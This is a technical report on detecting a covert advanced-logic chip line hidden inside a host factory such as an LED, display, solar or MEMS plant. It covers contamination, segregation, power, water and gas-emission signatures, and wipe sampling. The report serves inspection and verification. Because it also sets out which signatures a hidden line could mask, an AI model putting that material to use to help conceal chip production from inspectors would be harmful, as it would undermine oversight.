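Copper would cross the full 775-micrometre thickness of a wafer in under two minutes at this temperature, and in about six hours at room temperature if the silicon is lightly doped. Copper on the back of a wafer can therefore reach the transistors on the front. Iron takes about 45 minutes at 1,000 degrees, but tens of thousands of years at room temperature. The US solar laboratory NREL classes cobalt and nickel as fast-moving, like copper, and titanium and chromium as slower, like iron. Published diffusion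 rates may be too low for modern processing. In *The diffusion of selected transition metals in silicon during short anneals*, Sparks heated wafers for 5 to 300 seconds and found that some metals moved much faster than the literature predicted.

Gallium, indium and arsenic do a different kind of damage by replacing silicon atoms in the crystal and acting as dopants. Gallium and indium have one outer electron fewer than silicon, and arsenic has one more. Logic fabs add dopants on purpose, usually boron, phosphorus and arsenic, so arsenic causes trouble there only in the wrong place or amount.

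Dopants can still travel far if the wafer stays hot long enough. The testing company EAG (2020) found gallium about 2 micrometres deep and aluminium about 3 micrometres deep in the silicon under GaN transistors. The reactor that grows the GaN holds the wafer at around 1,000 degrees for far longer than a logic line's anneals. EAG's instrument can detect 10^13 atoms per cubic centimetre, or one per five billion silicon atoms, so these depths include very faint traces.

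Sodium and potassium carry an electric charge and drift through the glass insulator under a transistor's gate. This changes the voltage at which the transistor switches, by up to

ΔV = q × N × d / ε

where q is the charge of one ion, N is the number of ions per unit of area, d is the insulator's thickness and ε measures how readily it stores charge. For 10^10 ions per square centimetre, the shift is 46 millivolts in an oxide 100 nanometres thick, but only half a millivolt at 1 nanometre. Sodium was therefore a bigger menace to older chips, and still is to power devices with thick oxides, than to the thin insulators in a processor. Pan and Chin, in *Application of Ultraviolet Fluorescence in Wafer Surface Cleaning Analysis*, an older paper, rank it with iron as the most harmful impurity.

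### How few atoms it takes

The usual limit for a metal on the wafer surface is 10^10 atoms per square centimetre. The 2005 edition of the chip industry's roadmap, posted online by the Semiconductor Industry Association (2018), applies this limit to three groups: sodium and potassium; metals that dissolve in silicon or react with it, such as iron, copper, nickel and zinc; and calcium, which attacks the gate insulator. Gallium is not on the list, but fabs commonly hold it to a similar standard. At 10^10 atoms per square centimetre, the gallium on the surface of a 300-millimetre wafer would weigh less than a billionth of a gram.

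The roadmap's limit for iron inside the wafer is 10^10 atoms per cubic centimetre, or one iron atom per five trillion silicon atoms. The limit is this strict because metals collect in the strained and heavily doped silicon where the transistors are. If all the iron in a wafer gathered in the top 100 nanometres, its concentration there would rise almost 8,000-fold.

Some stages tolerate more metal. The roadmap allows more on new wafers than on wafers about to have the gate built, because cleaning in between removes at least half of the metal and up to 95 percent of the iron. The Semiconductor Industry Association's 2011 edition gives the same reason. Once the transistors are finished and wiring is being added, the limit rises to about 10^12, the figure that *Going beyond copper* (2019), a paper on growing graphene for chips, uses for that stage.

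A gallium example shows what the limit means for a transistor. The 10^10 gallium atoms on each square centimetre are about one for every 70,000 silicon atoms. If heat drives them all into the top 10 nanometres (10^-6 centimetres), the concentration there is

10^10 / 10^-6 = 10^16 atoms per cubic centimetre

and 10^11 on the surface gives 10^17. Older flat transistors had roughly 10^18 dopant atoms per cubic centimetre in the channel, the part under the gate, so 10^16 changes the doping by about 1 percent and 10^17 by about 10 percent. The source and drain have over 10^20, and neither amount matters there. The channel of a fin-shaped transistor is more exposed because it contains almost no dopant, often 10^17 or less.

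At this size it makes more sense to count atoms. A fin 50 nanometres tall under a gate 20 nanometres long has two sides totalling about 2,000 square nanometres. At the limit of 10^10 gallium atoms per square centimetre, it picks up 0.2 atoms on average, so about one transistor in five gets an atom. Each atom shifts the switching voltage by about 2 millivolts, out of a few hundred, which is harmless. At 10^12, a hundred times the limit, each transistor gets about 20 atoms and the shift is about 45 millivolts. That shift varies from one transistor to the next and would make many circuits fail.

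### The harmful elements in each kind of plant

The table lists elements that each kind of host plant typically uses, with a logic line for comparison. Individual plants vary.

| Plant | Dopants in silicon | Metals that create traps or attack insulators | Ions that drift in oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Indium, gallium, aluminium, boron, phosphorus | Copper, molybdenum, zinc, silver, calcium | Potassium, sodium |
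| LED | Gallium, indium, aluminium | Gold, silver, nickel, chromium, magnesium | Few |
| Radio and laser | Gallium, arsenic, indium, phosphorus | Gold, platinum, nickel, zinc, iron | Few |
| Silicon carbide power | Aluminium, phosphorus | Nickel, titanium, silver | Few |
| GaN on silicon | Gallium, aluminium | Magnesium, titanium, sometimes gold | Few |
| Solar cell | Boron, phosphorus, aluminium | Silver, lead, traces of iron and copper | Potassium, sodium |
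| MEMS only | Few | Gold, platinum, lead | Potassium |
| Image sensor | Boron, phosphorus, arsenic | Copper, tungsten | Few |
| Advanced logic | Boron, phosphorus, arsenic | Copper, cobalt, nickel, tungsten | Few |

III-V plants are not the only ones with awkward materials, and the logic line itself contains copper, the fastest mover of all.

Image-sensor fabs are probably cleaner than a logic line needs. The 2024 IRDS roadmap sets special limits on metals in the rinse water for sensors. Some of these limits are too low for instruments to check, and the roadmap lists this as a problem to solve in the next few years.

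### Whether atoms escape and reach other wafers

III-V work rules out logic production on the same site only if atoms from the host factory's wafers reach the logic wafers and harm them, and the operator cannot prevent this.

Atoms certainly escape from III-V materials. In *Heterogeneous Integration and Fabrication of III-V MOS Devices* (2011), Waldron, Nguyen and colleagues at the research institute imec placed small wafers of gallium arsenide, indium gallium arsenide and indium phosphide between pairs of 200-millimetre silicon wafers. They heated each stack in nitrogen for ten minutes at 350 to 500 degrees, then measured contamination on the silicon both where it had touched the III-V wafer and 3 centimetres away.

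Contact left detectable contamination every time. Away from the contact area, the team found arsenic that had evaporated from gallium arsenide at 350 degrees and above, and from indium gallium arsenide at 450 degrees and above. No gallium evaporated from any wafer. The results for indium phosphide are unclear because the paper says in one sentence that indium evaporated at 450 degrees and in the next that none did.

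Waldron and colleagues also tested whether a tool passes contamination to the next wafer. They ran twelve gallium arsenide wafers through a deposition tool at 400 degrees, then a plain silicon wafer. The silicon wafer came out with noticeably more arsenic than normal. At 300 degrees, neither gallium nor arsenic rose above the tool's usual background.

Their acid baths contaminated wafers less than the hot tools did. Silicon wafers that went through the acid straight after gallium arsenide picked up no extra gallium or arsenic, although the level in one bath rose slightly, to less than 2.5 parts per billion. Acid at that level contains about 2 × 10^13 gallium atoms per cubic centimetre. If a film one micrometre thick (a guess) dried on a wafer, it would leave about 2 × 10^9 atoms per square centimetre, a fifth of the limit.

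Growing III-V crystals contaminates wafers much more than processing them afterwards, because the growth gases reach around the wafer's edge to the back. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *Mitigation of arsenic contamination on the back side of si wafer*, found about 10^15 arsenic atoms per square centimetre on the backs of silicon wafers after gallium arsenide growth. That is more than one arsenic atom for every silicon atom on the surface, and 100,000 times the usual limit. Vert, Orzali and colleagues (2015), in *Backside and edge cleaning of III–V on Si wafers*, also found residue on the wafer's edge.

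So a logic wafer can pick up the host's atoms if it uses the same hot chamber, touches the same surfaces or travels in the same boxes. *Experimental Wafer Carrier Contamination Analysis and Monitoring*, by Zängle, Pfeffer and colleagues from Fraunhofer and Infineon's Dresden fab, studies these boxes. The tests at imec are no evidence that atoms would cross between lines that share none of these things.

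The harm depends heavily on the element and the dose. An arsenic dose of 10^15 atoms/cm² would ruin any transistor, while a gallium dose of 10^10 atoms/cm² would barely affect one. Gold is the most harmful material commonly used in III-V plants, so a plant with gold-free contacts poses a much lower contamination risk to nearby chip production. A violator might tolerate contamination that a commercial fab would not, because a minimal line has enough idle tools to make up for a low yield.

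### How fabs keep materials apart

Chipmakers have had to control copper contamination since they began wiring processors with copper in the late 1990s. They enclose each wire in a barrier film to keep the copper out of the silicon. They also divide the fab into copper and non-copper zones to keep copper-carrying wafers away from the tools that build transistors. Each zone has its own wafer boxes, often in different colours, and the software that routes wafers blocks moves to forbidden tools. Scanners and measuring instruments are often too expensive to duplicate, so fabs may share them between zones after cleaning the backs of the wafers, which touch the tools. Sharing matters for a minimal line, which might have only one or two scanners for all its layers.

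A mixture of hydrofluoric and nitric acid works well for cleaning the back of a wafer. It reduced metals to 10^10 atoms per square centimetre in *Wafer Backside Cleaning Strategies for High-k/Metal Gate Processing* (Kesters, De Waele and colleagues, 2005). Dilute hydrofluoric acid does poorly on bare silicon, especially against gold and similar metals, because it removes contaminants by dissolving the film beneath them, according to *Backside and Bevel Contamination Removal*. The same paper notes that makers of image sensors, magnetic memory and stacked chips now use transistor-building tools on wafers that already have contacts or wiring, which suggests that contamination zones are less strictly separated than they once were.

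Fabs can use the same methods against III-V materials. Lim and colleagues covered the backs of their wafers with glass before growth, and the arsenic there fell from 10^15 to 10^10 atoms per square centimetre. Vert and colleagues caution that traces of arsenic can remain even after protection and cleaning. According to Silicon Semiconductor's *Sematech optimises device processing to enable III-Vs on silicon*, the chip-industry consortium Sematech worked for two years on cleaning wafer backs in a 200-millimetre process and called this step critical for bringing III-V materials into 300-millimetre fabs. Sematech also had to plan for arsine, a very poisonous gas the work can generate.

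With GaN, fabs worry mostly about gallium. It does not evaporate easily, but plasma etching removes it from the wafer and can leave it in the chamber. Chlorine plasmas carry it away as a gas, while fluorine plasmas, common in silicon fabs, turn it into a solid fluoride that stays on the walls. Halder, Vranckx and colleagues (2013), at imec, describe their study as the first to analyse gallium contamination from GaN wafers in a CMOS fab, and they developed cleaning procedures to avoid it. Marcon and Saripalli, in *Slashing GaN costs with SILICON*, report that imec's contamination and processing teams found ways to prevent it, so that GaN wafers could run on silicon lines. Their article gives no measured gallium levels, so readers cannot check how much remained.

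The other obstacle was gold, which imec eliminated by changing the process. Electronic Specifier's *Imec processes first power devices on 200mm CMOS-compatible GaN-on-Si* describes working GaN devices that imec made on 200-millimetre wafers with standard CMOS tools in 2011. According to Marcon and Saripalli, contacts without gold were as good as the usual gold ones.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2020) made GaN radio circuits with CMOS tools, and the French institute CEA-Leti has a GaN process for CMOS cleanrooms (Pasini, 2023, *CEA-Leti develops new gallium nitride/silicon process technology*). X-FAB makes GaN devices and analogue CMOS chips in one fab in Dresden, according to Semiconductor Today. Imec planned to add full GaN capability to its 300-millimetre cleanroom by the end of 2025 (LaPedus, *Imec Launches 300mm GaN Program*).

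These examples show that III-V work and silicon transistor production can share a building. They are weaker evidence that advanced logic could be made there too, because the silicon chips made beside GaN are mostly power and analogue devices with much larger transistors.

### Shared tools, shared air or a separate building

Contamination is a serious obstacle only if the hidden line shares tools with the host plant. A logic wafer that went through an LED maker's reactor or a laser maker's gold-coating tool would almost certainly be ruined. In a GaN-on-silicon plant, a careful operator could probably share some tools, such as those for cleaning and lithography, but this would be untested at 7 nanometres. In most host plants, the hidden line would need its own tools anyway, because the existing ones cannot make advanced chips.

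Gallium contamination through shared air is a minor problem, because airborne GaN particles would themselves ruin the chips at about one two-thousandth of the level at which their gallium mattered. A GaN particle 0.1 micrometres across contains about 23 million gallium atoms, so it would take about 430 such particles on every square centimetre to reach 10^10 gallium atoms per square centimetre. The 2005 roadmap allowed new wafers only about 0.17 particles of roughly this size per square centimetre.

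Gases could also carry gallium or arsenic atoms, but trimethylgallium, the usual gallium source, ignites in air and turns to oxide smoke, which cleanroom filters catch. Plants keep arsine in sealed pipes and cabinets with alarms because it is dangerous. Sealed boxes and minienvironments also protect the wafers. Contamination between wafers that share only a room still needs to be measured directly, since the imec tests covered only wafers that shared a tool.

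The host's materials are hardly an obstacle if the logic line is in a separate building on the same site. The two lines might share a power supply, a gate and some staff. Staff can carry contamination on gloves and clothes, but changing clothes at the door prevents most of this. If the lines shared a plant for recycling rinse water, the operator would have to purify the water more thoroughly or give the logic line its own supply.

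Premise 2 therefore holds for nearly any host, as long as the logic line has its own tools and boxes. An inspector should not clear a plant because it uses gallium, arsenic or even gold.

### How fabs measure contamination

Fabs cannot see contamination at these levels, so they test for it constantly, usually with one of two methods.

In total-reflection X-ray fluorescence (TXRF), an X-ray beam strikes the wafer at an angle of about a tenth of a degree, so it reflects off the polished surface and barely enters the wafer. Atoms on the surface absorb some of the beam and emit X-rays at energies that identify each element. The method doesn't damage the wafer and can map the contamination. *Going beyond copper* measured 49 points on each sapphire wafer and found that some wafers were more contaminated before the graphene was added than afterwards, probably because people had handled them outside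 a fab.

Ordinary TXRF can typically detect contamination down to around 10^10 atoms per square centimetre, about the same as the contamination limit fabs need to enforce. It detects light elements poorly. Pan and Chin note that it misses sodium, and Waldron and colleagues could not have detected phosphorus below about 10^14.

Vapour phase decomposition (VPD) improves sensitivity by collecting atoms from the whole wafer. Hydrofluoric acid vapour dissolves the wafer's natural oxide, and a droplet then rolls across the surface and picks up the metals left behind. A mass spectrometer with a hot plasma source (ICP-MS) breaks the droplet into charged atoms and counts them by mass. If a 300-millimetre wafer holds 10^8 gallium atoms per square centimetre, a hundredth of the limit, the droplet collects 7 × 10^10 atoms, or about 8 trillionths of a gram. In a 0.1-gram droplet, that is about 80 parts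 per trillion, well within the instrument's range.

VPD measures average contamination across the wafer, so it cannot distinguish a smear left by a robot's finger from an even film. The droplet also needs a stronger chemical to collect gold, because gold sticks to bare silicon.

Engineers often check a tool for contamination by running a clean "witness" wafer through it. In *99.992 % 28Si CVD-grown epilayer on 300 mm substrates* (2018), researchers deposited many layers in a growth chamber, then left plain wafers in it for several minutes at 900 degrees. They detected no metal above the TXRF threshold on either face of the wafers.

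The measuring instrument can contaminate the sample. *Sputter-Induced Cross-Contaminations in Analytical AES and XPS Instrumentation* (2013) describes a laboratory that found gold on freshly cleaned silicon. The instrument had knocked atoms off gold-coated pieces mounted beside the sample, and some had landed on the silicon. New pieces of the same wafers showed no gold. Inspectors who relied on traces of metal would need clean control samples in every batch, or they could wrongly accuse a plant because of contamination from their own laboratory.

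### Signs of segregation an inspector could see

Many of the physical measures that keep materials apart are visible on a walk through the plant. They include boxes in different colours, labels on tools showing which wafers they may accept, a second changing room inside the first, separate drains for copper waste, and cleaning machines that treat only the backs of wafers. Pressure gauges beside the doors show which way the air flows. Plants keep a room at higher pressure than its surroundings to protect what is in it, and at lower pressure to contain anything dangerous.

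These precautions are normal at a mixed plant such as X-FAB's in Dresden, and an inspector would be more worried if they were missing. They are much more suspicious at a plant with nothing to protect from contamination. An LED maker has gallium in nearly every room and grows its crystals on sapphire, so it has no reason to keep any area free of gallium. A high-pressure room where staff test incoming wafers for gallium would be very hard to explain there, except as research on LEDs built over silicon circuits.

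The plant's contamination records may be more useful than the rooms, because they list which elements the staff test for, at what limits and on which tools. Staff at a solar plant have reason to test for iron, and staff at a GaN plant that shares tools with silicon production have reason to test for gallium. Neither plant has reason to hold one group of tools to a limit of 10^10 copper atoms per square centimetre while depositing copper with another group, unless it also makes silicon chips with copper wiring. A power-device maker could well do that, so the inspector should then ask which chips the plant makes and how many layers of wiring they have.

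## Power, water, chemicals and exhaust

Premise 3 is that the site's power, water and exhaust look normal for the declared product. All three leave traces outside the cleanroom, so inspectors could check some of them without entering the plant. Whether a logic line would stand out depends on how much the host plant already consumes, and a large display plant draws about ten times as much power as a small MEMS foundry.

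### What each plant consumes

TSMC used 34.7 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity and 153.3 litres of tap water for each mask layer on a wafer in 2025, according to its *2025 Sustainability Report*. A wafer that needs 80 masks therefore takes about 2,800 kWh and 12 cubic metres of water. That is about 39,000 kWh per square metre of silicon, compared with tens of kWh per square metre of glass at display plants.

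Display plants still use a great deal of power because they process so much glass. AUO's *2025 ESG Report* puts the company's worldwide consumption at 4.129 billion kWh, an average of 471 megawatts (MW). If ten equal sites shared that load, each would draw 47 MW. AUO's real sites vary in size, so this figure is only a rough illustration of a large display plant's load.

Most of these plants also use fluorinated gases. Fluorine turns solid silicon compounds into a gas that pumps can remove. In a display plant, the chambers that deposit silicon nitride on glass also coat their own walls, and the coating would eventually flake onto the panels. The plant cleans the walls with nitrogen trifluoride (NF3), which a plasma breaks up:

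4NF3 + Si3N4 → 3SiF4 + 4N2

Logic lines use the same method for cleaning and also etch patterns with gases such as carbon tetrafluoride (CF4). The US Environmental Protection Agency's draft *Inventory of U.S. Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Sinks*, covering 1990 to 2023, says a single 300-millimetre wafer may go through more than 100 steps that use fluorinated gases. MEMS plants use sulphur hexafluoride (SF6) and C4F8 for deep trenches. Solar cell plants mostly use CF4 for etching, and C2F6 or NF3 for cleaning after they deposit silicon nitride.

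LED plants depend on ammonia and hydrogen instead. The hydrogen carries the gallium compound into the reactor, and the ammonia supplies the nitrogen. About 0.1 grams of ammonia contains enough nitrogen for a 5-micrometre layer of GaN on a 150-millimetre wafer, but operators supply thousands of ammonia molecules for every gallium atom because ammonia breaks down slowly and nitrogen escapes from hot GaN. At a ratio of 2,000 to one, each wafer uses more than 200 grams of ammonia, and nearly all of it leaves in the exhaust. Makers of GaN on silicon need the same gases for growth, plus the fluorinated gases used in an ordinary silicon fab.

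The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives default factors for fluorinated gas emissions from these industries in its guidelines for national inventories. The 2006 factors, which the IPCC updated in 2019, assume that the plant destroys none of the gas. They add up to about 2.2 kilograms per square metre of silicon for chips, 5.4 grams per square metre of glass for displays and 5.2 grams per square metre for solar cells. By these factors, a chip plant releases about 400 times as much gas per unit of area as a display plant.

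In the table, the display power and water figures assume that AUO's ten sites are equal, and the logic figures describe a very large fab. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, says such a fab can use up to 38 million litres of water a day. At TSMC's ratio of electricity to water, it would draw about 360 MW. The LED, solar and MEMS figures are rough estimates that could be wrong by a factor of two. They assume an LED plant with 100 reactors, a solar plant that makes 10 GW of cells a year, and a MEMS plant about the size of Silex's.

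| Plant | Electricity per unit | Whole plant (MW) | Water (m³ a day) | Other gases and chemicals | Fluorinated gases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | 2,800 kWh per 300 mm wafer | up to 360 | up to 38,000 | Nitrogen, hydrogen, silane, strong acids, developer, copper and cobalt baths | CF4, CHF3, C4F8, NF3 |
| Display | tens of kWh per m² of glass | 47 | 1,600 | Nitrogen, silane, ammonia, metal etchants, developer | NF3, SF6, CF4 |
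| LED | 30 kWh per 100 mm wafer | 15 | 500 or more | Ammonia, hydrogen, trimethylgallium, chlorine | Small amounts |
| Solar cell | 0.5 kWh per cell | 60 | 11,000 | Silane, ammonia, potassium hydroxide, acids, silver paste | CF4, C2F6, NF3 |
| MEMS | 350 kWh per 200 mm wafer | 4 | 140 or more | Hydrogen fluoride vapour, xenon difluoride, potassium hydroxide | SF6, C4F8, CF4 |

The display water figure is the least reliable of the sourced numbers. *AUO Corp 2025 Annual Report with Sustainability Disclosures*, an online summary, gives the company's water consumption as 5.9 million cubic metres. The summary's energy figure is consistent with AUO's own, but its waste figure works out at 652 million tonnes, which is impossible for one company. "Consumption" may also exclude water that the plants return to rivers, in which case they take in much more.

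### Adding a logic line to a host

Suppose a host adds a line that starts 300 to 700 wafers a month, with 80 masks each. At TSMC's average, 300 wafers take

300 × 80 × 34.7 = 832,800 kWh a month

or a steady 1.1 MW. For 700 wafers the figure is 2.7 MW. Those loads are 2 to 6 percent of the display plant's consumption. AUO's electricity use fell by 5.5 percent in 2025 alone, about 2.8 MW for each average site, so a line on this scale would disappear into normal variation.

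That estimate is too low, because TSMC's average comes from fabs that run close to full. A small line must run its fans, chillers and vacuum pumps day and night, however few wafers pass through. Its exhaust scrubbers, which destroy waste gases, must also stay hot. TSMC describes electrically heated scrubbers, including backup units, that stand by at 700 to 1,000 degrees Celsius. When it put 2,444 backup units into sleep mode, it saved 85 million kWh a year, or about 4 kilowatts per unit.

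TSMC's newest plants show how large the fixed part of water use can be. In 2025, about 20 percent of TSMC's tap water went to seven sites or phases that it describes as still qualifying for production, including AP8, the former Innolux display plant. Excluding them would also lower its water use per layer by 20 percent, from 153.3 litres to 122.3, so they must have made almost no layers while using about 25 million cubic metres of water. Electricity follows a similar pattern. TSMC's 3-nanometre process made 50 percent more layers per kWh in its second year of volume production than in its first.

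Floor area gives a better estimate of a small line's power use. Fabs typically draw 1 to 2 kilowatts per square metre of cleanroom, including their tools, and a minimal line needs roughly 2,000 to 6,000 square metres. That gives a range of 2 to 12 MW, with 6 MW in the middle. At 300 wafers a month, 6 MW is 14,600 kWh per wafer, five times TSMC's average.

| Host | Host's own load (MW) | Added load at TSMC's average | Added load of a 6 MW line |
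|---|---|---|---|
| Solar cell, 10 GW a year | 60 | 2–4% | 10% |
| Display | 47 | 2–6% | 13% |
| LED | 15 | 8–18% | 40% |
| MEMS | 4 | 29–67% | 150% |

The LED plant would look quite different after the change. Its reactors run whenever it has orders, so its load might swing by 10 or 20 percent between good and bad months. A lasting rise of 40 percent would need an explanation. New reactors would be the obvious explanation, but an inspector could count them. Premise 3 therefore fails for most LED and MEMS plants. It is closer to holding for a big display or solar plant, at least for total power.

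If the operator has declared the display plant closed, it should draw perhaps a few hundred kilowatts for lights, pumps and security. A 6 MW line would draw many times that.

### Heat images and grid records

Nearly all the electricity a factory uses becomes heat, most of which leaves through cooling towers. Inspectors can use thermal satellite images to find the warm towers and estimate roughly how hard the plant is running. They can also count the towers in ordinary pictures.

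Koopmanschap and Barten report on a program that finds data centres in satellite images. It found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Those data centres were separate buildings. A 6 MW logic line inside a display plant would be harder to find, because it would add about an eighth to the heat from the existing cooling towers. Wind, humidity and the time of day change a thermal reading by at least that much. Heat images are more useful for checking claims that a plant is closed or nearly idle, and the state under inspection cannot refuse satellite observation.

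Grid records measure the load directly, so they can reveal smaller changes. Suppose a plant's monthly average load varies at random by 5 percent (a guess), or about 2.4 MW for the display plant. If an inspector compares the 12 months before a suspected change with the 12 months after, the uncertainty in the difference is

2.4 × √(2/12) ≈ 1 MW

A lasting rise of 6 MW is six times that uncertainty and should be easy to see, but a rise of 1.1 MW is not. The formula is too optimistic because it treats each month as independent. Demand for panels rises and falls over several years, so a plant's load can drift by several megawatts for innocent reasons.

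The inspector can remove much of the drift by comparing power with output. A display plant that processes 10 percent less glass should use somewhat less electricity, though not 10 percent less, because its cleanrooms run regardless of output. The comparison also has to account for efficiency projects. AUO's staff proposed 1,097 energy-saving measures in 2025, which saved 174 million kWh, equivalent to an average of about 2 MW per site. If a plant has such a programme but its consumption doesn't fall, the inspector should ask why, though the reason may simply be new display equipment.

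Koopmanschap and Barten note that data centres draw a flat load around the clock, but so do cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories. A flat load is even less useful for identifying chip fabs, because display, LED and solar plants also run day and night. An inspector would need the utility's cooperation to see the load records, and a state that owns the grid could edit them.

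### Water meters and permits

At TSMC's average water use per wafer, a line that starts 300 to 700 wafers a month would take about 120 to 280 cubic metres of tap water a day, though a line that small would probably need more. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.45 million joules, so a cooling tower uses roughly 35 cubic metres a day for each megawatt of heat it removes. A 6 MW line therefore needs about 210 cubic metres a day for cooling alone.

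That is 13 percent of the display plant's 1,600 cubic metres, the same share as for power, but the share is lower if the plant returns much of its water. For the solar plant it is only 2 percent. The hidden line would not be noticeable in a whole region's water statistics. TSMC's fabs in the Tainan science park use 120,000 cubic metres a day, 12.4 percent of the local supply, and the hidden line would use about a six-hundredth as much as those fabs.

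Water use is a weaker guide to a plant's activity than electricity use, because plants recycle water. In 2025 TSMC reused 319 million cubic metres and drew 127 million from the mains, so mains water was about 28 percent of the total. A host that installed a better recycling system could add a production line without drawing more mains water, and a plant whose recycling system broke down would draw much more without producing more. *Expert Assessment* suggests that differences in recycling may explain why estimates of the industry's total water use disagree.

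Water permits are weaker evidence still, since they usually set a maximum and companies ask for more than they expect to use. But they can list the treatment equipment, which is useful because ultrapure water for advanced logic has to meet tighter limits on particles, silica and organic matter than water for display glass. Making televisions doesn't explain the expense of polishing part of a plant's water to the limits of a 7-nanometre fab.

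### Exhaust gases

The chip and display industries already have two ways to estimate their fluorinated emissions, and inspectors could use both. The international standard ISO 19694-7 covers calculation from a mass balance and from stack measurements. Document Center's *ISO-19694-7 Stationary source emissions* lists its scope as chips, MEMS, solar devices and displays. In a mass balance, the plant starts from its gas purchases:

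emissions = C × (1 − U) × (1 − d)

where C is the amount of gas the tools consume, U is the share they break up, and d is the share of the rest that scrubbers destroy. Suppose a plant uses 100 kilograms of NF3, its tools break up 98 percent and its scrubbers destroy 95 percent of the remainder. Only 0.1 kilograms comes out of the stack.

The amount in the stack depends far more on the scrubbers than on production. If a fault cut d from 95 to 50 percent, emissions would rise tenfold while the plant made the same number of panels. Purchases are steadier evidence because the plant has to buy the 100 kilograms however well the scrubbers work.

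The plasma also makes new gases. According to EPA, NF3 cleaning often generates CF4, sometimes in amounts comparable to the leftover NF3. AUO's direct emissions rose by 12 percent in 2025, to 75,700 tonnes of carbon-dioxide equivalent (CO2e), a unit that expresses each gas by its warming effect. They rose mainly because the authorities began to require the company to count CF4 that forms while its scrubbers destroy NF3. An inspector who saw only the totals might suspect a new production line.

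Fluorinated gases caused about 1.7 kilograms of CO2e per mask layer at TSMC in 2025, after treatment, or 0.13 tonnes for an 80-mask wafer. At that rate, a hidden line that starts 300 to 700 wafers a month would emit about 480 to 1,100 tonnes a year. That is 6 to 15 percent of an average AUO site's direct emissions, and a single accounting change can shift reported emissions by that much.

TSMC reports that it abates 96 percent of its fluorinated gases. If that means it destroys 96 percent of the gas, a line with no scrubbers would emit 25 times as much, or 12,000 to 28,000 tonnes, which exceeds the direct emissions of an entire average AUO site. *ForgetMeNot* (2025), which models these emissions, finds that they rise as nodes shrink and that EUV lowers them for a given node because it takes fewer steps. A line using repeated DUV exposures would therefore emit more than an EUV line of the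 same size.

The US reporting threshold falls in the middle of this range. Electronics plants must report if they would emit at least 25,000 tonnes a year without controls, according to EPA's *Electronics Manufacturing 2017 Industrial Profile* (2018). On the estimate above, a separate line reaches that threshold at about 630 wafers a month. EPA estimated that only 24 to 56 percent of facilities reported at the time, though they produced 75 to 90 percent of the emissions.

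Emissions reports also make it harder to tell a chip line from the factory that hosts it. EPA's *GHGRP Electronics Manufacturing* puts chips, LEDs, MEMS, LCDs and solar cells in a single category, in which 46 facilities reported emissions of 5.5 million tonnes in 2023. Each fab has to choose one classification, and EPA believes some plants that make both chips and MEMS report all their emissions under chips. A plant could also report its chip emissions under MEMS.

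When the host factory's production is low, a hidden line has even more room to emit without standing out. AUO claims carbon credits for destroying SF6 at two of its display sites. For 2022 and 2023 it submitted credits for 166,640 tonnes of CO2e, 34 percent below plan, because production was much lower than expected. The shortfall of about 87,000 tonnes is more than the hidden line would emit in two years without scrubbers.

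Individual gases are better evidence of advanced chip production than gas totals. Advanced lines use small amounts of unusual gases, such as CH3F, which etches silicon nitride beside the transistor gate without cutting into the silicon, and C4F6, which etches deep, narrow holes. EPA estimates that all US chip plants together emitted 2.2 tonnes of CH3F and 0.9 tonnes of C4F6 in 2023, against 239 tonnes of CF4. Regular deliveries of either gas would be hard to explain at an LED or LCD plant. They would be easy to explain at a site that also makes older chips or memory, so they would not help identify advanced production there. Both gases would also be hard to detect in the stack, since scrubbers destroy most of the little that leaves the tools.

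Fluorinated gases are therefore better evidence of hidden chip production in an LED plant than in any other type of cover factory. LED plants use few of these gases, while even a small logic line needs them at more than 100 steps per wafer.

### Wastewater

TSMC sorts its liquid waste into 39 streams and treats polishing waste that contains copper separately from polishing waste that contains cobalt. It recovers both metals and sells them as bars. Measuring copper at a display plant would not help inspectors detect chip production.

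A logic line that polished half a micrometre of copper off each of 12 wiring layers would remove 3.8 grams per wafer, or 1.1 kilograms for a month's output of 300 wafers. In 2025, AUO used 555 tonnes of copper in the metal plates from which its machines deposit wiring. An average AUO site would use 4.6 tonnes a month, about 4,000 times as much as the logic line would remove. The plant etches off most of the copper that lands on the glass.

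Cobalt is a more promising marker because AUO does not count it among the main components of its products, while many advanced chip processes use it in contacts or to line and cap the copper wires. If the hidden line polishes 50 nanometres of cobalt from each wafer (a guess), it releases about 9 grams a month. Diluted in the display plant's 48,000 cubic metres of monthly water, that is about 0.2 micrograms per litre. A plasma mass spectrometer like those fabs use to check wafers can measure this. But clean rivers commonly contain about as much cobalt naturally, and treatment would remove most of the line's cobalt before the water left the site.

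Inspectors would learn more from drains inside the plant, before the waste streams mix. A separate drain for cobalt slurry would itself be hard to explain in a television factory.

Other chemicals have too many innocent sources to identify a logic line. Logic lines discharge arsenic, boron, ammonia and fluoride, all of which are in TSMC's index of water pollution. But solar plants use boron and fluoride, LED plants release large amounts of ammonia, and gallium arsenide plants release arsenic. Display, LED and MEMS plants also discharge developer, the alkaline liquid that washes away exposed coating in lithography, as logic lines do.

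### Wipe samples

One nuclear inspection method might also work at chip plants. Since the 1990s, IAEA inspectors have wiped equipment, floors and ducts with cotton cloths and sent the cloths to laboratories that look for single particles of uranium. An enrichment plant releases a few such particles however carefully its staff work, and the ratio of uranium isotopes in a particle shows how enriched it is.

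No inspectorate has used wipes to look for hidden chip production, and nobody has measured how well they would work, so the case for them rests on analogy. The quantities at least look favourable. The gate insulator in an advanced transistor contains hafnium, which display, LED and solar plants rarely use. A film 2 nanometres thick on a 300-millimetre wafer weighs about 1.4 milligrams. A millionth of that on a cloth would be 1.4 nanograms, over 100 times what a mass spectrometer needs.

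The analogy is weakest when interpreting a positive result, because hafnium, unlike highly enriched uranium, occurs in nature. It makes up one or two percent of natural zirconium, which factories have in ceramic parts and grinding powders. The ratio between the two elements could help identify the source. Dust from ordinary ceramics would contain dozens of times more zirconium than hafnium, while chipmakers buy hafnium compounds from which suppliers have removed nearly all the zirconium. The ratio would be harder to interpret at memory fabs, which use both elements.

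Germanium, which advanced lines grow into the source and drain, is also unusual in display plants, though some MEMS plants build moving parts from silicon-germanium. Tin would be useless as a sign of EUV scanners, which make their light from tin droplets, because it is also in solder and in the transparent electrodes of displays. Image-sensor fabs can contain hafnium, cobalt and copper for legitimate reasons, because some of them also make logic chips. Wipe samples would work best in LED, LCD and solar plants, which have the fewest other uses for these elements.

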